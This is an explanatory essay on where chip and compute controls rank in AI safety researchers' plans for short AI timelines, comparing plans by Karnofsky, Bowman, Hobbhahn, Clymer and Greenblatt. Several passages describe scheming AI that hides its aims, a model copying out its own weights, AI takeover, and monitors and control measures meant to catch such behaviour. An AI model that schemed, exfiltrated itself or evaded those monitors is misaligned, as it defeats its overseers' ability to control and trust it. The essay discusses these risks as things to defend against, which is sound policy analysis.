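# Compute governance in researchers' plans for short AI timelines

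## What short-timeline plans and compute controls are

Compute governance is the branch of AI policy that governs AI through the hardware used to train and run it. Advanced AI systems need a lot of processing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialized chips in data centers. Whoever controls the chips has some control over what developers can build. Since 2023, several AI safety researchers have published plans for what to do if AI matches the best human researchers within a few years. Most of them give chip controls low priority, and several leave them out.

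### Plans for an early arrival

"Short timelines" is the view that AI able to replace top AI researchers will probably, or quite possibly, arrive within a few years of writing, typically by 2027 to 2030. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research expected AI systems that could finish eight-hour machine-learning engineering tasks in 2026, and a system that could replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of ability in 2027. By 2028, he expected the companies to be running between 10,000 and a million automated researchers. He asked people who expected slower progress to assign this scenario a probability of more than 10 percent, which he thought was enough to call for a plan.

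The milestone is based on a researcher's work because AI that can do AI research can speed up the development of its successors. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at the AI company Anthropic, made this a working assumption of his plan, *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024). *The Checklist* allows that substantially superhuman systems might follow human-level ones within months or a few years. A short-timeline plan is a proposal for what to do before the milestone and during the interval after it.

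Hobbhahn wrote because he could not find a detailed plan of this kind in public. He found Bowman's checklist and a 2022 list by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, "insufficient for the magnitude of the stakes," though he granted that neither man had meant his list to be complete. He imagined an AI company saying that it fully expects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by 2027. The company would carry out any plan he gave it that caused a delay of no more than three months, and he asked what he should tell it. He offered an answer, called it a low-effort post, and asked others to improve on it. He also wanted AI companies to publish their own plans, with secrets removed, so that governments, academics and civil society could find the flaws.

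Later that month, Josh Clymer, another safety researcher, addressed the same need. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) sorted the existing proposals into rough types: stop now, build faster, govern everything well, or race at some times and pause at others. Clymer was not satisfied with any of them. He wrote that some described what the world would do if everyone were paying attention, while others were so practical that they dismissed measures that might prove essential, such as international governance.

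Karnofsky had already objected to the word "plan" because it suggests that failure is certain unless several specific things go right, as when someone starts a company. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky (2023) preferred to speak of a set of plays, each of which helps somewhat even if people neglect the others. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. If he leaves a play out of the playbook, that does not mean he considers it useless.

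These plans are personal documents. Bowman wrote that nothing in his piece was a firm commitment by Anthropic and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. The plans therefore differ from company safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, as Bowman described it in September 2024, the company tested its models for dangerous abilities and committed to pausing if its safeguards fell short. Clymer made the same distinction, writing that outsiders could not enforce his plan and that a company could not use it to justify its conduct. Treaties differ even more from these plans because they bind states and take years to negotiate.

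*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard academic survey of compute governance, describes 12 possible mechanisms without prescribing any, and its 19 authors disagree about which, if any, would be desirable. A plan for the next three years has to rank such measures, because money, staff and political attention spent on one are not available for another. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, handled this problem by writing more than one plan. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts them by political will, meaning how much governments and companies will give up to reduce the risk from AI.

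| Author | Published | Employer at the time | Intended reader | Expected arrival of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | June 2023 | Not stated in the post | People choosing what to work on, and critics of his outlook | No date given |
| Bowman | September 2024 | Anthropic | Anthropic or a similarly placed developer | Probably this decade, if it is possible at all |
| Hobbhahn | January 2025 | Apollo Research | AI companies, and researchers who could write a better plan | 2027 |
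| Clymer | January 2025 | Not stated in the post | A responsible AI developer | Early 2028 at the latest |
| Greenblatt | October 2025 | Redwood Research | No single actor | About 15% by the start of 2029, 45% by the start of 2033 |

Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was co-founder and president of Anthropic and held significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he warned that this might affect his views. Clymer writes about an imaginary developer called Magma, a name Karnofsky had used for the same purpose in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* Magma's only aim is to prevent takeover by AI or by a small group of people using AI.

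The dates in the last column refer to somewhat different milestones. Bowman meant AI that could take over any job a person can do remotely. Hobbhahn's threshold was the replacement of one top researcher, while Greenblatt's was the full automation of AI research and development. Clymer's date is also a premise of his plan and has no probability attached. Greenblatt is the least committed of the five to an early date. At the start of 2025 he put the chance of reaching his threshold by the start of 2029 at 25 percent. He cut that to 15 percent in August, as he explained in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), then raised it to a little under 30 percent in 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Because his estimate changed this much within about a year, he has good reason to want plans that do not depend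 on one date.

### Why compute can be governed

AI developers combine three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another, and a departing employee can remember an algorithmic idea and take it elsewhere. Chips, however, are physical objects, and each can be in only one place at a time. Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute governance on this difference.

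They name four properties of compute. It is detectable, because training a leading model often takes thousands of chips in one large, power-hungry data center. It is excludable, because chips are physical products that a seller or government can withhold from a given buyer. It is quantifiable, because engineers can count the chips and their operations. Its supply chain is also extremely concentrated.

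Concentration is the easiest of the four to measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity to fabricate the most advanced chips. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory to supply its processor with data. Three firms make that memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and TSMC then packages it with the processor, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the AI compute that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

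The fact that an outside group can produce such figures is some evidence that compute can be counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds estimates of who uses the chips to the group's earlier estimates of who buys and owns them. But these estimates have acknowledged gaps, and the missing chips are the ones a regulator would most want to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments can rule out a secret and dangerous AI project if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else. A count that covers 71 percent of chips, or even 90 percent, leaves room for a large hidden project.

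Sastry and colleagues do not claim that governing compute is enough. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, some dangerous specialized models need little compute, and every restriction gives its targets a reason to evade it or build their own supply chain.

### Denying, monitoring, capping and acquiring

Compute controls are measures that deny, monitor or cap access to compute in order to steer AI development.

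Export rules are the clearest example of denial. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in 2026 it both loosened and tightened the terms. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of applications to export certain chips to China. In November, the bureau moved to restrict remote use of chips as well as their sale. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes how Chinese companies had avoided the sales restrictions by renting time on advanced chips in data centers outside China. Since November 19, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips that go into data centers providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final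 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) adds that the rule extends license requirements to shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that chips will be re-exported from there.

Monitoring means finding out where chips are and how they are being used. The mechanisms surveyed by Sastry and colleagues include requiring cloud providers and AI developers to report how much compute they use for training, and keeping an international registry of chips. The US Congress has been considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to come with some means of checking whether smugglers have diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) describes the options in the bill, from periodic inspections to "pings," in which a chip signals its location. Legislators were still negotiating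 the act as part of the annual defense bill in mid-November 2026.

Industry has sent mixed signals about whether location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chip designer Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

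A cap limits either the compute used in one training run or the total supply of chips. The compute used in a run is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second will perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. A regulator could forbid runs above a set number of operations. It could also build the limit into the hardware, an idea Sastry and colleagues include in their survey. Large training runs depend on thousands of chips exchanging data at high speed, so a physical limit on the links between chips would make it hard to join them into one very large machine while leaving each chip useful for smaller jobs.

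Denial and caps can have opposite effects on American companies. If the United States keeps chips from China, these companies keep or lengthen their lead, the time by which they are ahead of their nearest competitor. A domestic cap on training runs slows them. Someone who wants to win a race can therefore favor export controls and oppose caps, so knowing that someone supports "compute controls" is of little use without knowing which kind.

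Acquiring compute for oneself is not a compute control, since it restrains nobody, but the two are easy to confuse because the plans use the word "compute" for both. Bowman wants Anthropic to find enough compute to stay near the frontier of AI capability, arguing that a company that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute to safety. He puts this goal near the top of his list for the period before human-level AI. The goal also gives a company a motive to resist caps on its own supply. A company's decision to devote some of its chips to safety research is also not a compute control, and belongs with its other internal practices.

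### What compute controls compete with

Most of the other measures in the plans fall under three heads.

Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to detect when they do not. Bowman defines alignment as meaning that developers "can confidently steer the behavior of the AI systems they deploy." Alignment research also includes work on "control," the design of safeguards that would hold even if a system tried to get around them. Hobbhahn uses "monitoring" to mean this sort of work rather than a chip registry. An example is software that checks a model's reasoning for signs of deception.

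Security in these plans mainly means protecting a trained model's parameters (its weights) from theft or unauthorized copying. The weights are the product of the whole training run, and a thief who has them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The model could also be the thief, if it copied its own weights out. Security overlaps with compute controls in one area, chip hardware. Clymer suggests that an AI company press chip makers for hardware features that keep weights safe, and features built into chips might one day let a regulator govern their use without knowing where the chips are. A measure's category depends on its purpose in the plan, so Clymer's proposal counts as security because it is meant to stop theft.

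Lab practice covers what tests an AI company's models must pass before release, who may approve a risky step, what evidence would make the leadership pause, and how much of this the company tells the public. It includes company safety frameworks and what Hobbhahn calls a safety-first culture.

An AI company can begin any of this work on its own, but licensing exports or capping a rival's training run requires a government, perhaps several. Bowman, Hobbhahn and Clymer all wrote mainly with such a company in mind, so giving compute controls low priority in their plans may reflect what a company can do as much as any judgment that the controls would fail.

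## How a plan ranks its measures

Hobbhahn sorts his measures into layers, so their order is clear. Karnofsky and Bowman give no complete order, and neither has a heading for compute controls, so readers have to infer how those controls rank from what each author asks for and leaves out. Readers can easily infer too much, because a measure can end up low in a plan in several ways and for quite different reasons.

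### Four forms of low rank

The simplest way for a plan to rank compute controls low is to leave them out. The reader then can't tell whether the author never thought of them or studied them and decided against them.

An author can also postpone the controls until something else happens, such as the arrival of AI systems that can help design and enforce them. Waiting does little harm if human-level AI is 20 years away, but if it is three years away, a measure left for the second half of the plan may come too late to matter.

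Some plans make compute controls depend on something their authors cannot bring about, most often a government's willingness to make the sacrifices involved. Greenblatt's plans work this way. A conditional measure has no single rank because it can be central in one scenario and absent from another.

Reliance on compute controls is hardest to spot when the author doesn't mention them, which makes them look unimportant to the plan. In these cases, the author calls for a result that would be very difficult to achieve without control over compute, such as an end to dangerous AI projects in other countries, but does not say how anyone would achieve it.

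We can't tell from the form of a ranking why its author placed compute controls low. He may think they would do little good even if governments adopted them, or that they would do a great deal of good but governments will refuse. He may also be writing for someone who has no power to adopt them, such as the head of an AI company.

A measure that would reduce risk less can still rank higher if it is more likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worldwide agreement on chips would cut the risk of catastrophe by 50 percent but has a 2 percent chance of happening, while a new way of testing models would cut the risk by 5 percent and has a 50 percent chance of working. The expected reduction is 1 percent for the agreement and 2.5 percent for the test. A careful author would therefore rank the test first, even though the agreement would cut the risk ten times as much if it happened.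 If the chance of an agreement rose to 10 percent, its expected reduction would be 5 percent, and the author should rank it first.

What would change a plan's ranking of compute controls also depends on why the author ranked them low or left them out. An author who doubts that the controls are achievable should rank them higher when a government becomes willing to act. An author who left them out because the intended readers couldn't implement them should include them when writing for a government. Neither change would affect the ranking if the author thinks the controls are unimportant. Karnofsky has written for several kinds of reader since 2022, so comparing his plans is close to a test of which reason applies to him.

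### Karnofsky's four plays

Karnofsky organizes *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* around four categories of work. For each, he asks how a small improvement on the status quo could noticeably raise the odds of avoiding catastrophe, and how a big success could leave the world in a very good position even if the other three categories were going poorly.

| Category | Small success | Big success |
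|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Modest advances make the feedback that trains AI more accurate, which may be enough for the first human-level systems | A cheap technique that still works on systems far beyond human ability |
| Standards and monitoring | Several leading companies adopt a voluntary, imperfect standard for dangerous abilities | Governments turn the standard into law, and the United States enforces it abroad |
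| A successful, careful AI lab | A competitive company pays for safety work and sets practices that others copy | The company gains a lead of several months and uses it for automated safety research |
| Information security | Even a state would find it difficult to steal a powerful model reliably | Mostly not applicable, apart from a "somewhat far-fetched" environment that could contain misaligned AI |

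Karnofsky does not rank the four against each other, and he thinks most people can reasonably choose among them by personal fit. He ranks compute controls only by leaving them out of the four, and his two questions do not explain the omission. Information security made the list although he could barely think of a big success for it, and compute controls would probably have done at least as well on those questions. Even an incomplete chip registry would make a large secret project riskier to attempt. A complete one, backed by governments, could hold back dangerous projects while alignment research was failing.

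More likely, Karnofsky saw compute controls as one possible tool for enforcing standards. In his small success, companies volunteer to follow a rough rule about what their models can do, so nobody needs to count chips to find them. If a model seems able to copy itself and survive on its own, the company may not release it, or train a much larger one, without strong evidence of security and alignment. He expected companies to find ways around the rule, but thought bad publicity and unhappy employees would still make them more careful.

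The big success starts with the same volunteers. They create work for auditors and test designers, and governments later hire these people and write their methods into law. Then the United States, perhaps with other countries, enforces the standards internationally or "just blocks development of AI," using anything from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare or worse. Karnofsky thought people gave up on international standards too quickly because they had treaties in mind. He pointed out that the United States has imposed various things on other countries without a treaty or their permission.

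To do this, a government would have to find foreign projects, establish that they broke the standard, and stop them. Spies and defectors could reveal some projects. Establishing a violation is harder, because the standard concerns what a model can do, and a hostile developer will not hand over its model for testing. The enforcer would need some outward sign, and the most visible one is a large cluster of chips that uses a lot of power, for the reasons Sastry and colleagues give. Hardware also matters for stopping a project. Sanctions work best when they withhold something the target needs and cannot make, such as advanced chips, and a cyberattack can halt a training run by disabling the machines it runs on.

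General trade sanctions and threats might be enough against one small country, but they would probably not be enough to make dangerous AI "quite difficult and risky" to build anywhere, which was Karnofsky's hope. His best case for standards therefore relies implicitly on compute controls.

*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) imagines that a fictional company, Magma, is within a year of building transformative AI and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy it. A fictional International AI Agency tracks dangerous projects and acts against them. The analysis suggests that large compute providers could give preference to developers the agency endorses. It also offers a more speculative idea, that chip makers could build AI chips that let outsiders monitor their use or even shut them down. Rivals could then trade access to these features, somewhat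 as countries let each other's surveillance planes fly overhead under the Treaty on Open Skies. If all else fails, the agency might recommend that governments suppress dangerous AI by any means necessary, including cyberattack and a credible threat of military intervention.

In a companion piece from the same year, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky postponed much of the difficulty. He proposed that Magma's own AI systems, once safe enough, could design ways for companies and governments to monitor one another without exposing trade secrets, and could help a government detect violations and enforce its rules. Alignment therefore comes first in practice, since the enforcer needs trustworthy AI before it can enforce very much.

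### Carl Shulman's arithmetic

Another reason to put alignment first appears in the notes to the playbook. Karnofsky had argued that even regulations that companies can game may change behavior a lot. He quoted a reply from Carl Shulman, a researcher whose conversations with him had shaped the piece. Shulman compared AI with nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He wrote that opponents cut the adoption of both by more than half, and that the countries that kept using them did not take over the world's energy-intensive industry or food production.

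AI is different, in Shulman's view, because its inputs grow so fast. He estimated that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra processing power, grows fourfold or more per year. A defector with a sixteenth of the resources could then pose the same danger within one or two years. If resources multiply by *g* each year and the defector starts with a fraction *f* of what the others have, the delay in years is log(1/*f*) / log(*g*). In Shulman's words, "exponential regulatory decay only buys linear delay." With *g* at 4, the delay is two years if *f* is 1/16, and cutting *f* to 1/64 adds only one more year.

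Shulman did not think this made regulation pointless, because an extra three, six or 12 months might be enough to get alignment to work. But it does suggest an order of importance. A regulation that can't block an explosion in AI capabilities altogether can only delay it, so the regulation's value depends on the research people do in the extra time.

However, the calculation assumes that the defector's growth rate is fixed, and a control on chips could change that rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one of the two doublings in each year's fourfold growth came from more and better chips and the other from better algorithms. A defector who could buy no new chips would then only double its effective compute each year. It would need four years to grow sixteenfold, unless its algorithms began to improve faster. Shulman's point is therefore weaker against rules that restrict the chip market than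 against rules that don't.

### What Karnofsky told other readers

In February 2023, four months before the playbook, Karnofsky addressed governments directly in *How major governments can help with the most important century*. Compute controls did not take a leading place there, which suggests that his intended readers were not the only reason he left them out of his other work. He wrote that he was "honestly nervous" about most ways in which governments could get involved. He argued that governments find it harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense, and that they tend to think about beating other countries when they should also be thinking about a danger common to all.

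Karnofsky advised governments to avoid premature action, train and hire people who understood the risks, and gather intelligence on AI capabilities in other countries. Further down, among several ideas that seemed worthwhile and fairly safe, he suggested keeping options open for future monitoring and regulation. His example was an article in Matthew Yglesias's newsletter, *Slow Boring*, probably *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* (2022). According to its subtitle, "an obscure Dutch manufacturer could be the key to regulating artificial intelligence." This is presumably ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. Karnofsky was postponing compute controls even when he wrote for the people who could impose them. He doubted that governments were ready to regulate well, which is a judgment about whether the controls were achievable.

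Later in 2023 he wrote in *We're not ready* that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making general AI more capable. The pause would also cover building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, such as Nvidia's H100 chip. He thought decades or more was plausibly the right amount of time to spend paused, or alternating between small steps and further pauses. A freeze on AI chip production is about as strong as a compute control can get. He had left it out of the playbook four months earlier, but clearly not because he thought such measures were worthless.

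He wanted a pause partly because he saw a risk of more than 10 percent that transformative AI would arrive within a few years, and he did not think the world could have adequate protections ready by then. He did not campaign for one because he doubted he could get the pause he wanted, and he was unsure whether a weaker version would help.

Karnofsky considered two weaker versions. In the first, Congress would have broad public support to forbid training runs above the compute level of the best existing models until scientists had a convincing way to bound the risk. He called this "probably a good thing" even if enforcement began weakly and chip production continued. The second was a pause by executive order, with spotty enforcement and no effect on hardware, which the next administration would probably overturn. He thought this would be bad. He also worried that companies would keep stockpiling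 chips and improving algorithms during a temporary ban on large training runs, and that progress afterward might be much faster than if nobody had paused. He held all these judgments with low confidence. They are an example of conditional rank, because his opinion of the same compute cap depends on the law behind it and on what happens to the supply of chips.

He worked on company policies because he thought they could win support from people who disagreed with him about the risk. Many people who would never accept an immediate pause might accept a promise to pause under certain conditions. He also worried that readers might mistake his "lack of active advocacy" for opposition to outcomes he supported.

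Without some way to restrain other developers, though, a company can keep its promise only as long as its rivals' actions allow. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky said that any success story must eventually include a framework for stopping dangerous systems. When Wiblin asked about companies that refused to join, Karnofsky suggested that a standard could let its members go ahead with a dangerous system once they showed that someone else was about to build one. This exception keeps careful companies from falling behind, but it also lets the least careful developer determine when the limits on everyone else end.

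He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and his later statements put even more weight on what is achievable. In an 80,000 Hours interview that July, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he saw no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy. He still recommended working to change companies, citing his years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Campaigners it funded had persuaded many companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, but in government they had to fight over every line of every law. He said regulation would have done more for the animals, but companies were far easier to change. He offered this as an analogy and did not claim that AI would go the same way.

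He also defended the goal of keeping the United States ahead in AI, arguing that a country with a big lead might be better placed to propose that everyone stop racing. This goal may give him a reason to favor export controls.

Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says Karnofsky led its development. The policy now opens with recommendations for the whole industry, separate from what Anthropic plans to do alone. Karnofsky gave his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy had based its requirements on what would make the risk low. Some of them, such as protecting models from the most capable state attackers, turned out to be unachievable in the time available unless the company paused or slowed drastically. For the new safety roadmap, he and his colleagues looked for goals that were both important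 and achievable. Ranking measures this way excludes any that need a government from the company's own plan, however much good they might do.

The recommendations for the industry are more revealing, because he had no reason to limit them to what Anthropic could do. He wanted rules that he and Anthropic could endorse if "there were a surge in political will" and people asked what regulation would make the risk low. He proposed a system like the US Food and Drug Administration's, in which AI developers would have to make the case that their systems pose little risk. He did not mention a cap on compute or a freeze on chips.

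This might mean that by 2026 Karnofsky thought judging models mattered more than restricting hardware. But the 2023 essay described an ideal world, while the 2026 recommendations had to be ones a company could support as law, so the contrast does not prove that he changed his mind. The recommendations also leave the same gap as the playbook. The Food and Drug Administration can keep a drug off the American market, but a foreign AI developer can train and use a model without ever selling it in the United States. Karnofsky is much clearer about how his expectations of governments had changed. He wrote that he was "sad and disappointed" by how little interest there was in regulation he would consider sufficient, and that progress in 2023 had pointed to a very different 2026.

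### Bowman's checklist

Bowman wrote *The Checklist* for a single company. It has three chapters and 25 goals. The first chapter has 19 of the goals and covers preparation while the best models are still below human level. The second covers the period when human-level AI does much of the safety research. Its six goals include security against the most advanced state attackers and a solution to alignment that would hold for superhuman systems. The third chapter, which begins when AI is broadly superhuman, has no goals because Bowman hoped the company would have made its most important decisions by then.

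The first goal is for Anthropic to find enough compute to stay near the frontier. Bowman called it "perhaps our top priority" in the first chapter, subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding. None of the 25 goals would limit anyone else's compute.

Bowman's plan gives governments some roles. Anthropic would work with them to strengthen society's defenses, for example by making critical infrastructure harder to hack. It would also prepare clear demonstrations of emerging risks for policymakers, and a government body might help judge whether a model is safe enough to release. By the third chapter, Bowman expected governments to be so involved that Anthropic would have few major decisions left to make. It should help hand any that remained to institutions with democratic legitimacy. He did not ask governments to restrain other developers along the way, but he hoped Anthropic's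 example would show those developers that strict safety and commercial success can go together.

This leaves the plan short of time. Bowman wanted Anthropic to be ready to pause for as long as it took to develop adequate safeguards, and he warned that nobody could promise when they would be ready. He discussed what a pause would do to the company's finances and morale, but not what its competitors would do in the meantime. Time could also run short in the second chapter. The company must solve alignment for superhuman systems before that chapter ends, and Bowman expected that it might end abruptly if AI began to speed up its own development, which a competitor could bring about. In a reply to the checklist, Greenblatt asked for more effort to gain time as well as for stronger security. Limiting other developers' compute is one way to gain time, but Bowman's plan depends on such limits less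 directly than Karnofsky's best case for standards does. A large enough lead would also provide time, and staying near the frontier at least keeps that possibility open.

A fair objection is that a checklist for one company shouldn't be expected to cover export licenses or treaties, so leaving out compute controls is no more informative than leaving out tax policy. Bowman explained that his role and background had tilted the piece toward technical research.

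Karnofsky's other writing contains the kind of evidence that would answer the objection. He wrote for governments, said what he would do if it were all up to him, and explained which versions of a compute cap he would oppose and why. Bowman's checklist contains nothing comparable, so readers can't tell from it whether he had a low opinion of compute controls or considered them someone else's responsibility.

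A smaller clue to Bowman's ranking is his call for several independent organizations to judge whether AI systems are safe, with so much public trust that a developer who avoided them would look highly suspicious. He called this the "most urgent safety-related issue that Anthropic can't directly address." So he can't have left measures out only because they weren't his reader's job. Among the measures that other people had to carry out, he considered independent judges more urgent than limits on compute. But the most urgent need is not always the most important one, and these organizations may need years to earn that much trust.

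Bowman also proposed a test, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, for Anthropic's safety policy. If the policy is well written, another developer that adopts a copy of it as a binding rule should behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see, even with someone in charge who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense. The test does not cover a company that refuses to adopt any rules, which is the case where a government would have the most use for control over chips.

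## The argument for planning without compute controls

Hobbhahn's plan is easier to test than Bowman's because Hobbhahn stated his assumptions. In *What's the short timeline plan?* he assumed that alignment research would produce no breakthroughs, that developers would keep building AI in roughly the same way, and that governments would pass no major laws. None of his measures is a compute control. To find out why, we can change one assumption at a time and see whether his measures would change.

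### Two minimum goals

According to Hobbhahn, a company must have secured its model weights and algorithmic secrets by the time AI can replace a top researcher, because nobody can be sure that whoever runs a stolen copy will apply the safety work done on the original. Hobbhahn also wanted to prevent people inside the company from retraining the model without oversight.

Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, must not be scheming successfully. A scheming AI pursues its real aims while hiding them from its developers. A company could meet this goal with a model that doesn't scheme, or with safeguards that stop a scheming model from achieving its aims. Hobbhahn focused on this system because people would use it to make its successors safe, and they couldn't rely on its research if they couldn't trust it.

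Hobbhahn then described a situation in which meeting these goals might be enough. One project, or a few, almost certainly in the United States, builds AGI. The US government and military protect it from spies and hackers, and the public has no access to its best models. The project uses its most advanced model largely for safety research, doing perhaps 100 years of human work in less than a year, and applies the results to the next model. He called this a "minimal stable solution." He thought human-level AI could be used for things other than building more powerful successors, but he set these aside because he assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing.

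### Two layers of measures

The first layer contains what Hobbhahn thought any plan must include, starting with readable reasoning. Leading models work through hard problems in writing before they answer, so people can check the text for bad intentions, provided it reflects what drives the model's behavior. Hobbhahn wanted companies to preserve this feature even if doing so made ordinary uses twice as expensive and high-stakes uses five times as expensive.

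If the reasoning stays readable and honest, the company's main defense is software that monitors what its models write and do, and the backup is control that does not depend on reading the model's reasoning. Otherwise, the roles are reversed. The rest of the layer is research on when and why models scheme, evaluations (tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and whether the safeguards catch it), and physical and computer security. Hobbhahn doubted that a company could put every recommended security measure in place within two or three years, so it would have to choose among them.

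Hobbhahn's second layer reduces risk substantially but comes after the first. It includes improvements to current alignment training and longer-term research on how models work internally and how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. He also wanted companies to explain their safety plans to their own staff, then to outside experts and the public. Last, he wanted a safety culture of a kind he thought only militaries might have today, though he considered it probably impossible to build in time. If a company could manage only part of it, he wanted its leaders to agree on what evidence would make them pause, and then look for that evidence.

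Hobbhahn wrote that a great plan would have a third, fourth and fifth layer, which he did not describe. He compared his plan to fitting a car with brakes before anyone has thought about airbags or seat belts. The missing layers might include compute controls. But he said he stopped at two layers because he was making conservative assumptions about alignment techniques, so he may have had more technical work in mind.

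### How compute drops out

Hobbhahn never argued against compute controls. The case for leaving them out follows from his assumptions:

1. AI that can replace a top researcher may arrive by 2027.
2. AI companies will accept a delay of at most about three months.
3. No major treaty or law will arrive in that time.
4. A plan should rest on what is achievable under these conditions.
5. The plan should therefore consist of things companies can do themselves.

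The conclusion excludes export licenses and caps on rivals, which need a government, however much good they would do.

Hobbhahn still wanted "sufficiently good international AI governance", but he listed it among the conditions he would not plan for. Others were trustworthy company leaders, no war that diverted the project from safety, and no sabotage of training runs by other countries. He did allow for some small steps by governments, such as making a few voluntary commitments compulsory or requiring outside audits. Good enough international governance would probably require a major treaty, though an informal understanding between the United States and China might do. Hobbhahn did not say what he would count as sufficient.

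### How well the premises hold

The premise about the date needs only a modest probability, since Hobbhahn thought anything above 10 percent called for a plan. Later evidence supports at least that much. *Have we already lost?* (2026) argues that AI has progressed fast enough that nobody can rule out roughly full automation of coding by 2028. Greenblatt's latest estimate for the start of 2029 is also well above 10 percent. Still, someone who gives an early arrival a 10 percent chance has reason to omit compute controls only from the plan for that case. They also need a plan for the more likely case of a later arrival, and that plan may include compute controls.

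Hobbhahn offered no evidence for the three-month limit, which comes from his imagined conversation with an AI company. If anything, the limit now looks generous. According to *Have we already lost?*, many companies' safety policies don't mention ending a model's deployment, and Anthropic has made its own policy substantially less strict.

But Hobbhahn himself noted that a company unwilling to pause for more than three months might also be unwilling to make the sacrifices needed to keep its AI's reasoning readable. Michael Dickens raised a related doubt in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* (2025). AI companies assign a small minority of their human researchers to safety, and Dickens expected them to divide their AI researchers in the same way. He also expected the leading company to keep saying that it couldn't spare its AI for alignment, because a rival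 would be a few months behind.

A commenter replied that it might be enough for a company to keep devoting a small share of its resources, such as 5 percent, to alignment, because the AI doing that work will improve along with the AI doing everything else. Alignment might even benefit more from these improvements than other AI research, because it currently depends more on labor and less on compute. The commenter thought that pausing for even a few years at about human level would "massively improve the situation," but considered such a pause unlikely.

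If Dickens is right that competition causes the problem, the three-month limit isn't fixed, because a company could wait longer if a government also slowed its rivals. How much delay a company will accept therefore depends partly on what governments do, which Hobbhahn treated as a separate assumption.

If AI speeds up alignment research tenfold, a three-month delay allows as much research as two and a half years at the old pace, and a nine-month delay allows as much as seven and a half years. Limiting rivals' compute is one of the few ways to get the additional six months.

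The premise about governments has largely held so far. *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left* (2026) reports that the European Union had pushed compliance deadlines back to 2027 and 2028, that the United Kingdom relied on voluntary cooperation, and that the United States had revoked its own executive order on AI. However, some compute controls don't need a treaty or a new law. The US Bureau of Industry and Security changed its rules on AI chip exports twice in 2026 without either. Even if Hobbhahn is right about treaties and legislation, export controls would still be available. His premise is a much better reason to leave out an international cap on training runs than to leave them out.

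Hobbhahn's scenario also depends on government action, because the US government and military protect the AI project. A commenter on security argued that AI companies almost certainly could not reach the highest level of security on their own within two or three years, so they would need either heavy government investment or a plan that still worked after a capable state had stolen their models. Hobbhahn is counting on a government that will protect an AI project but won't pass a major law about AI. This is possible, since a government may be more willing to protect a national asset than to restrain it, but it means that companies can't carry out the plan alone.

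The remaining premise, that a plan should rest on what is achievable, makes sense for a list of minimum requirements. A safeguard that works without help from governments is worth having whether or not they help. But while doubts about governments are a reason not to depend on them, they don't justify skipping preparations that take little effort and would be valuable if governments did act.

BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan* offers two questions for judging a plan: what happens if its key assumptions prove wrong, and how does it handle people who refuse to take part? If governments do more than Hobbhahn expected, his measures will still work, but he has prepared nothing for those governments to do.

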